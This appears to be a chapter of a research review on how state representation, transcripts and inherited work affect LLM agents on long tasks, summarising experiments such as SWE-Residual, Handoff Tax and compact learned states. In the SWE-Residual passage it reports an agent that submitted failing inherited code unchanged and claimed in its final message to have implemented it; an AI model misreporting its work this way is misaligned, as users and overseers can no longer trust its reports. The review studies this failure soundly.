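Even when the variables are chosen perfectly, the designer must still decide how to show them to the controller. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of presentation alone. Their agents process tables in a chain of 16 steps, such as sorting rows or selecting columns, and each step creates a new table. At every step, the agent sees the current tables and two possible instructions, picks one of the instructions and writes the command for it.

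In the full view, the agent sees the contents of every table made so far. In the compact view, it sees the contents of only the tables that the correct next step uses, and just the names of the others, marked "available". The researchers trained separate agents on each view, using the same 800 actions, and tested every agent in both views on the same 50 new workflows. The table shows how many workflows each agent completed.

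| Model and training run | Trained full, tested full | Trained full, tested compact | Trained compact, tested full | Trained compact, tested compact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, run 1 | 45 | 24 | 0 | 50 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, run 2 | 49 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, run 3 | 35 | 46 | 0 | 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 50 | 0 | 49 |

Agents trained on the compact view were almost perfect in it but completed nothing in the full view, even though the tables, tools and correct actions were the same in both. History can't explain the difference either, because the system writes a new prompt from the current state at every step and includes no record of earlier actions except the latest error message.

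The full view also contains enough information, since other agents learned to use it. The names alone are enough to pick the right instruction, which is the one whose input table exists and whose output table does not. Both views show those names, so an agent that had learned this rule and could ignore the extra contents would do equally well in both.

The failure doesn't come from mistakes that build up over a workflow. When Nie and colleagues placed the compact-trained 8B agent in correct states at points along the workflow, it chose the right action in 799 of 800 cases in the compact view but in 336 in the full view. Picking between the two instructions at random would give about 400.

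One likely shortcut is to choose the instruction whose input table is visible. The compact view makes this possible because the evaluator uses the correct answer to decide what to show. To see how much this hint matters, Nie and colleagues named the relevant tables in both views. They took an agent trained on four-step workflows in the full view and tested it on 20 of the longer workflows. It completed none in the full view without the hint, 7 in the full view with it, and 19 in the compact view with it. The hint therefore explains only part of the difference between the views.

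Another experiment removed this shortcut. Both instructions used the same table, and the right one depended on whether that table contained a negative number. The compact view always showed this table, so agents couldn't choose an instruction based on whether the table was visible. The researchers made pairs of tasks that differed in a single cell, which held −1 in one task and +1 in the other. Agents trained on the compact view got both tasks right in all 50 pairs when shown that view, but in only 9 of 50 when shown the full view. This time, agents trained on the full view did no better than chance even in that view, so the full view may simply be harder to learn from.

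These results don't identify what about the full view causes the failures, because the extra tables change the prompt's length, the relevant table's position and the number of distractions all at once. Length alone seems an unlikely cause, since adding eight irrelevant tables to eight-step workflows more than quadrupled the prompt's length but hardly changed one agent's accuracy.

Training on an equal mixture of both views did not reliably fix the problem. In a small trial, an agent trained this way completed all ten workflows in the compact view but only one of ten in the full view.

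The pattern also depends on the task. On ScienceWorld, with a 27-billion-parameter model and differently constructed views, agents trained on the compact view completed 8 of 30 runs in the full view and 6 of 30 in the compact view. The agents trained on the full view were the ones that failed when the view changed, completing 7 of 30 runs in the full view and none in the compact view.

Moving to another domain usually changes both the task and its presentation, so an evaluator should also change each one separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent completes 90% of household tasks when it sees a short list of relevant objects, and 40% of office tasks when it sees a full inventory. If it completes only 45% of the household tasks with a full inventory, the inventory alone is enough to cause most of the loss. The evaluator should then test the office tasks with a short list. If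 the agent completes 85% of them, it can handle office work but has trouble with inventories. If it completes 45%, either change alone is enough to cause most of the loss, and there is no single way to divide the loss between them.

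## Language-model agents: inheriting the work or the transcript

A language-model agent usually keeps no separate record of the current state. At every step, the software around the model sends it the whole transcript so far. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, write this input as

$$c_t=(o_1,a_1,\dots,o_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t),$$

where each $o$ is an observation and each $a$ an action. The agent uses this history as its state, although part of the real state, such as files and running programs, is outside it.

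An evaluator can give a new agent the earlier agent's environment, its transcript or both. A new agent that receives only the environment is taking a rebuilt-state test. If it also receives the transcript, it can continue much as the earlier agent would have. The transcript is enough on its own only if the work changes nothing outside the transcript, as when an agent searches the web to answer a question. In a programming task, a transcript without the edited files would describe changes that the new agent's files don't contain.

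### Work that looks finished

In the *SWE-Residual* benchmark, a coding agent inherits only the environment an earlier agent left, including its files. The benchmark has 198 starting states from 111 tasks. Of these states, 165 come from 90 tasks in DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks in code repositories. The other 33 come from 21 tasks in Terminal-Bench, where the earlier work can include installed software and running programs.

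Li and colleagues produced the states by giving three open-weight models up to eight hours per task. They kept a final state only if the model had changed something, declared the task complete, and still failed the hidden tests. Two reviewers then checked that each attempt was a coherent effort to meet the request and that the tests matched the request.

For DeepSWE, Li and colleagues applied the saved patches without committing them, so the new agent could see what had changed but not any commit messages that explained why. For Terminal-Bench, they reran the recorded commands and then saved each machine. They also confirmed that the hidden tests still failed on each rebuilt state.

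Nobody tells the new agent that there was an earlier attempt or that it failed. The median DeepSWE state already passes 98.4% of the hidden tests, but this overstates the progress because some tests pass before any work begins. Still, just over half of these states fail only one to three tests.

Li and colleagues compared five agents on the same tasks, starting either from a clean start or from the inherited work. The table shows success rates in percent and drops in percentage points.

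| Agent | DeepSWE, clean | DeepSWE, inherited | Fall | Terminal-Bench, clean | Terminal-Bench, inherited | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2 | 20.0 | 52.2 | 47.6 | 14.3 | 33.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9 | 15.4 | 53.5 | 38.1 | 14.3 | 23.8 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6 | 33.5 | 32.0 | 71.4 | 36.5 | 34.9 |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8 | 13.0 | 44.8 | 42.9 | 20.6 | 22.2 |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1 | 30.6 | 20.6 | 33.3 | 12.7 | 20.6 |

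On DeepSWE, the two agents that do best from a clean start rank third and fourth when they inherit work. GPT-6-Sol ranks first, and Qwen-3.8-Flash rises from last to second. The Terminal-Bench figures are less precise because there are only 21 tasks with one clean run each, so a single task is worth nearly five points.

In the usual failure, which Li and colleagues call "acceptance bias," the agent relies on the inherited work instead of the request to decide what is left to do. In 59% to 88% of failed DeepSWE runs, depending on the agent, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. The agents passed 73% to 88% of those tests from a clean start, but only 14% to 48% from the inherited work.

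In one case, Gemini-3.8-Flash inherited an encryption package that failed 11 hidden tests, all of which the model had passed from a clean start. It looked through the changes and ran the package's own tests. After these passed, it submitted the package without editing any files. In its final message, it claimed to have implemented the package.

Every agent inspected the inherited changes, and none discarded them all. In failed runs, the agents kept 86% to 99% of the earlier agent's lines. Keeping them can be reasonable, because nobody had told the agents where the uncommitted changes came from, and deleting them could have destroyed a user's work.

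Agents that inherited the work rarely changed files that the earlier agent had wrongly left alone, which is harder to excuse. They changed at least one such file in only 7% to 15% of runs, although they opened such files in 38% to 64%. Agents that started clean changed at least one in 41% to 48% of runs.

For three of the agents, runs that kept more of the inherited lines than usual succeeded 14 to 23 percentage points less often. This is partly because a run that changes nothing cannot succeed. GPT-6-Sol had identified the defect and tried to repair it in 11 of 30 sampled failures, while three other agents each did so in at most two of 30.

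### A different state, not a different history

The drop in performance from a clean start to inherited work does not by itself measure history dependence, because the agent starts with an empty history in both conditions but from a different state in each. An agent that responded only to the present state could show the entire drop, just as robots without memory failed in relay evaluation.

The inherited state isn't simply a harder problem either, at least on DeepSWE. The agents could use Git, the version-control system, to restore the original repository and start again with the same budget. An agent that did this whenever it had serious doubts would lose little more than the time it had spent checking. The fall therefore depends largely on how an agent judges flawed work. An evaluator could tell half of the agents that the hidden tests fail, to see how much of the fall comes from not suspecting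 a fault.

Measuring history dependence requires keeping the files the same and varying how much of the earlier transcript the new agent sees. Three groups have done this, and their results seem to conflict.

### The same files, with and without the transcript

*Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a test by Letta, a company that develops memory systems for agents. GPT-4o-mini, a weak model, attempted tasks from Terminal-Bench, and five stronger models took over from its failures. They succeeded 11.2% of the time on average, against 26.3% on the ordinary benchmark. Letta does not state whether the 26.3% covers only the tasks that GPT-4o-mini failed. If it covers all of them, part of the fall comes from leaving out the easier tasks, which GPT-4o-mini solved.

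That doubt doesn't affect the comparison between kinds of handover. The stronger models did best with the environment alone, worse when a summary of the earlier actions was added, and worst with the full list. These are 2025 models, and Letta gives no figures for the three conditions.

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) found that the transcript usually helps. They interrupted a Qwen model during 75 programming tasks, at moments such as its first edit or first test result, which left 181 half-finished repositories. Three successor models took over each one with the files alone, with notes, or with the full log of what Qwen had done. The researchers instructed these models to treat notes and logs as evidence to check against the repository.

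| Successor | Solved: files only | Solved: with summary | Solved: with full log | Median events: files only | Median events: with summary | Median events: with full log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4% | 51.4% | 52.5% | 99 | 53 | 41 |
| Gemma | 42.5% | 44.2% | 49.2% | 49 | 33 | 21 |
| Devstral | 34.3% | 43.6% | 49.2% | 175 | 123 | 73 |

With the full log, successors needed fewer than half as many events (model actions or tool results), because they no longer had to work out what Qwen had changed and tested. Notes with fixed headings gave similar results to free-form summaries. For Qwen and Gemma, the gains in solved tasks from either kind of notes could be due to chance.

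The solved rates include 61 repositories, out of 181, that were already correct and that the successor only had to avoid breaking. Of the 110 that still needed work, successors finished 14% to 24% with files alone and only 24% to 28% even with the most helpful view.

Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, offer a likely explanation for the disagreement. They switched models partway through tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. They used a weak and a strong model from each of two families, Claude (Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7) and GPT-5.6 (Luna and Sol). The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over seven switching points.

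| What the second model receives | Claude, weak to strong | GPT, weak to strong | Claude, strong to weak | GPT, strong to weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean start | 79.2 | 83.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |
| Files only | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |
| Files and first model's summary | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
| Files and full transcript | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |

Subtracting one row from another separates the effect of the files from that of the transcript. When a strong model takes over from a weak one, GPT loses 4 points from the inherited files and another 12 from the transcript, while Claude loses about 7 from the files and 3 from the transcript. When a weak model takes over from a strong one, GPT gains about 12 points from the files and 6 from the transcript, and Claude gains 6 and 5.

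In any column, the bottom three rows use files from the same kind of handover, so the differences between those rows show that the transcript affects success even when the work is the same. The size of the effect is less certain, because each task ran only once in each configuration and the prompts differed in more than the transcript. A model that received only the files was told that a previous agent had worked on the task, while a model that received the full transcript was not told about the switch. The model with the transcript may have trusted the earlier reasoning more because it looked like its own.

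The results of the other two studies also fit an explanation based on the direction of the handover. In *Recovery-Bench*, strong models did worse when they inherited the transcripts of a weaker model that had failed. In the main experiment of *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki interrupted the earlier model without selecting for failure, and in at least one pairing (Qwen to Qwen) that model was no weaker than its successor. But the studies also differ in their tasks and instructions, so the relative strength of the models may not be the only reason their results differ.

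Continuing from a bad transcript can also cost more than starting over. When Opus continued from Haiku's full transcript, the whole run cost \$1.61 on average. Discarding Haiku's work and starting Opus afresh cost \$0.90, including the cost of the Haiku run, and raised the share of tasks solved by ten percentage points.

In web research, the transcript holds nearly all the progress. Ganz and colleagues switched from the weak GPT model to the strong one during 200 BrowseComp questions, which require long searches. The strong model inherited the full transcript and still recovered 96% of its advantage over the weak one. The inherited search results saved it about three of 33 steps, although the weak model had taken 23 steps to collect them.

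### Errors in the transcript

A transcript from another agent differs from the receiving agent's own in many ways, so researchers have planted errors in a model's own transcript to test one difference at a time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models on a task that requires no planning. The model has a dictionary that gives each word a number. In each turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. An agent with a constant accuracy of 99% per step would have about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake.

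To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as right if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the previous total was 41 instead of 40 and the next number was 7, 48 counted as right.

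Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the transcript reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more mistakes when it sees its own past mistakes. This is almost purely history dependence, since an error 50 turns ago has no bearing on how to add 7 to the latest total.

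Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not. Reasoning also helped models do many steps in a single turn. Without writing out its reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps, while its reasoning version, R1, completed more than 100. These models are now old, so we can infer little about current models from these figures.

A shorter context window would also remove old errors. In the running-sum task, this should in principle do no harm as long as the dictionary stays in the window, because the model needs only the latest total and the new word. But other tasks depend on much earlier events. Chittepu and colleagues found that, on household and science tasks, an agent that saw only recent history succeeded 10 percentage points less often than one given a carefully chosen state of the same length.

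An evaluator also has to check whether extra text does harm by itself, since a long transcript may contain no errors. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested this on Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off. The model processed up to 400 records, adding two numbers from each and keeping a count of the records. It made no counting errors in 20 runs. When Serval put irrelevant text before every record, the count went wrong in all 20, while the sums showed no clear change.

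Text with useful information caused the same problem. A list of the record codes the model had already seen helped it recognise repeats, but the counter again failed in all 20 runs. Made-up codes in the same format did about as much damage as the real ones. The experiment could not establish whether the text's relevance makes any difference.

Serval also planted a single error by adding 10 to the counter in the model's own history. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number. The transcript contained every record, so the model could have counted them, but it apparently relied on its last answer. When Serval put the correct count before each later record, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in every run.

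The reminder also prevented failures when irrelevant text was present. Over 200 steps, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant text alone and in none when the correct count followed that text. It failed in 19 when neutral words of the same length replaced the reminder. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs in which Serval could test this, eight recovered for at least five steps, but four of those later went wrong again.

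The reminder is a sufficient summary, but the transcript already contained the same information. The reminder put it where the model would use it. Serval supplied the correct count from outside, so the experiment does not show that an agent could reliably produce its own reminders.

### One instruction, whole or in pieces

A person using a chatbot often adds requirements one at a time. Suppose a user asks for a function that sorts names, then asks for it to ignore capitalization, and then for it to put blank names last. After the last message, the model has the same requirements as if the user had given them all at once. But the transcript also contains the two attempts the model wrote before it had all the requirements.

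Laban, Hayashi and colleagues built a test of this kind in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). According to Serval's summary, they found that models do not recover after taking a wrong turn in a conversation. A model may therefore do worse when an instruction is given in parts, even though it ends up with all the information.

An evaluator can test whether the model's earlier answers cause the failure by first putting all the pieces in one message, with the same wording and order. If the model succeeds there but fails in the conversation, the wording isn't the problem. The evaluator can then keep the conversation but delete the model's own answers, which separates the effect of those answers from the effect of receiving the pieces over several turns.

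Ganz and colleagues used 535 of these divided tasks to test switching models partway through, so they did not compare whole and divided instructions. When the strong Claude model took over, it recovered 86% of its advantage over the weak one, despite inheriting the weak model's early answers. When the weak model took over, the pair kept only 31% of that advantage. No model can fully solve such a task before the last piece of the instructions arrives, so the model working at that point matters most.

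A user could also restate all the requirements in a new conversation, which leaves the failed attempts behind.

### A compact state instead of the transcript

If an agent's transcript contains misleading or useless material, it might do better with a short description of the present. Chittepu and colleagues searched for such descriptions automatically. They replaced the growing transcript with a state that a small program updates after each step:

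$$s_t=\phi(s_{t-1},o_t,a_{t-1}).$$

The program $\phi$ computes the new state $s_t$ from the old state, the new observation and the last action. The agent sees only the task and $s_t$. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, one program for putting an object in its place tracked the agent's location, the places it had searched, where the object was, whether the agent was holding it and the current stage of the task.

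A language model proposed changes to the program, and the researchers kept versions that worked well when the agent used them. A version was acceptable if the agent succeeded at least 90% as often as with the full transcript and used less input than with the initial program. The agent did not have to take the same actions. This is a looser requirement than having no history dependence. If success is all or nothing, then

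$$J_{\text{full}}-J_{\phi}\le\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}[D_t],$$

where $J$ is the success rate, $H$ the number of steps and $D_t$ the total variation distance between the agent's action probabilities with the transcript and with the compact state. If $D_t$ averages 0.01 over 20 steps, the success rate can fall by at most 20 points. The reverse does not hold, since an agent may act quite differently and still succeed.

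The researchers learned a separate program for each of ten task families, six in ALFWorld and four in ScienceWorld. They also tested a standard summariser, a language model that condenses older parts of the transcript when it gets too long. The table gives success rates on new tasks from six of the ten families.

| Task family | Full transcript | Learned state | Standard summariser | Change in input with learned state |
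|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place an object | 100% | 96% | 94% | −71% |
| Cool and place an object | 76% | 74% | 59% | −70% |
| Place two objects | 90% | 86% | 83% | −7% |
| Lifespans | 100% | 92% | 92% | −48% |
| Classification | 50% | 44% | 50% | −57% |
| Forces | 42% | 75% | 33% | +5% |

Over all 202 ALFWorld test tasks, the success rates correspond to 171 completed tasks with the full transcript, 170 with the learned states and 154 with the summariser. The summariser's largest loss was on tasks that involve cooling and placing objects, with six fewer successes out of 34. A general summary may leave out a detail that matters only later, such as whether an object is already cold. Programs for such tasks can store that detail explicitly.

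Chittepu and colleagues also tested ACON, which improves the summariser's instructions by learning from successes and failures. It scored 25% on heating and placing objects, against 74% for the full transcript. But most of ACON's ALFWorld scores do not match the number of test tasks given in the paper. They would fit 12 tasks per family, so they are weak evidence.

The ScienceWorld results are also uncertain because each family had only 12 to 16 test tasks. On the forces tasks, the full-transcript agent's score ranged from 42% to 92% across runs, so the apparent gain there is very weak evidence that the learned state helps.

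The learned state remained close to a copy of recent history for the forces tasks and for placing two objects. These tasks may need more of the past, or the search may have missed a better program. The search plausibly missed one for placing two objects, because the summariser cut the input by 43% and completed only two fewer tasks out of 29.

### Training on the present state

Chittepu and colleagues gave their agents compact states without further training. In *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, Yuan and Xie (2026) instead used compact states during reinforcement learning.

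The simplest example is a combination lock with ten positions and two moves at each one. The right move advances the lock, and the wrong one resets it to the start. One small network received the current position, and another received the list of earlier moves. The first network learned the combination within 30,000 training steps, but the second had not opened the lock after 800,000. The second network's task was much harder because nine moves can form 512 sequences, while the lock has only ten positions.

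Yuan and Xie then trained the language model Qwen3-4B on three kinds of logic puzzle. In one version, the model received the current state of the puzzle before each move, and in the other it received the starting position and its own earlier moves.

| Puzzle | Trained on earlier moves | Trained on current state |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 92.3% | 97.1% |
| Sokoban | 2.5% | 76.1% |
| Futoshiki | 0.2% | 75.0% |

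In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, so a model that sees only the moves must work out where every box has ended up. In the current-state version, something else tracks the boxes, such as the game itself or a separate model trained to predict the next state. The gains therefore come from both a shorter input and help with tracking. An evaluator could separate these effects by giving the model both the current state and the earlier moves. If it still did well, the help with tracking would be the main benefit.

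These puzzles also have complete states that are easy to write down. In software work, files and test results form a nearly complete state, but an agent may also need to know that a user rejected an approach an hour ago. If the state omits that rejection, training on it cannot teach the agent to respond correctly.

### Old notes and fresh reasoning

A compact state can also go out of date. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) studied this in *Computation, Not Memory*, using a small file system in which an agent had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. At the start, the agent saw which files were locked. It then received occasional messages that a particular file's lock had changed, but not whether the file was now locked or unlocked. A file that started unlocked and changed twice would be unlocked again, so the agent had to keep track of every change.

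The transcript always contained enough information to do this. Qwen3-8B still broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete files when it answered directly, compared with 1.4% to 2.3% when it reasoned before each action. Keeping its earlier reasoning in the transcript lowered the rate by half a percentage point, which could be chance, but in episodes twice as long it lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%, even when the model also reasoned afresh.

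Mouseli and Moayedi tested the effect of outdated notes. They chose 75 situations in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then announced a change that locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases with the old note in the transcript and in 10 without it. With fresh reasoning and the old note, it moved the file in 21 cases.

All 21 of these errors involved files whose locks had also changed earlier, so the model may have confused the new announcement with an old one. In a rerun, labelling each announcement with its place in the sequence reduced errors from 26 to 13. The labels had no clear effect when the model did not reason. A summary for another agent should therefore include when each fact was last known to be true.

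Mouseli and Moayedi also gave the agent reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different, and the agent acted on that reasoning even when its own transcript contradicted it. Earlier turns thus seem to affect the action largely through what the model writes about them just before it acts, so a correct transcript may not help if that reasoning is wrong.

An accurate table of the current locks did not work as well as the model's own reasoning. A reminder of the correct count was enough in Serval's experiment, but there the model only had to add one to that count. In the file system, the model still had to decide which files the rule allowed it to move. Mouseli and Moayedi tested only the file task, and both experiments used small models. Larger models may make better use of such a table. An agent may also need practice with a new format, like the agents that failed when Nie and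 colleagues switched them between compact and full views.
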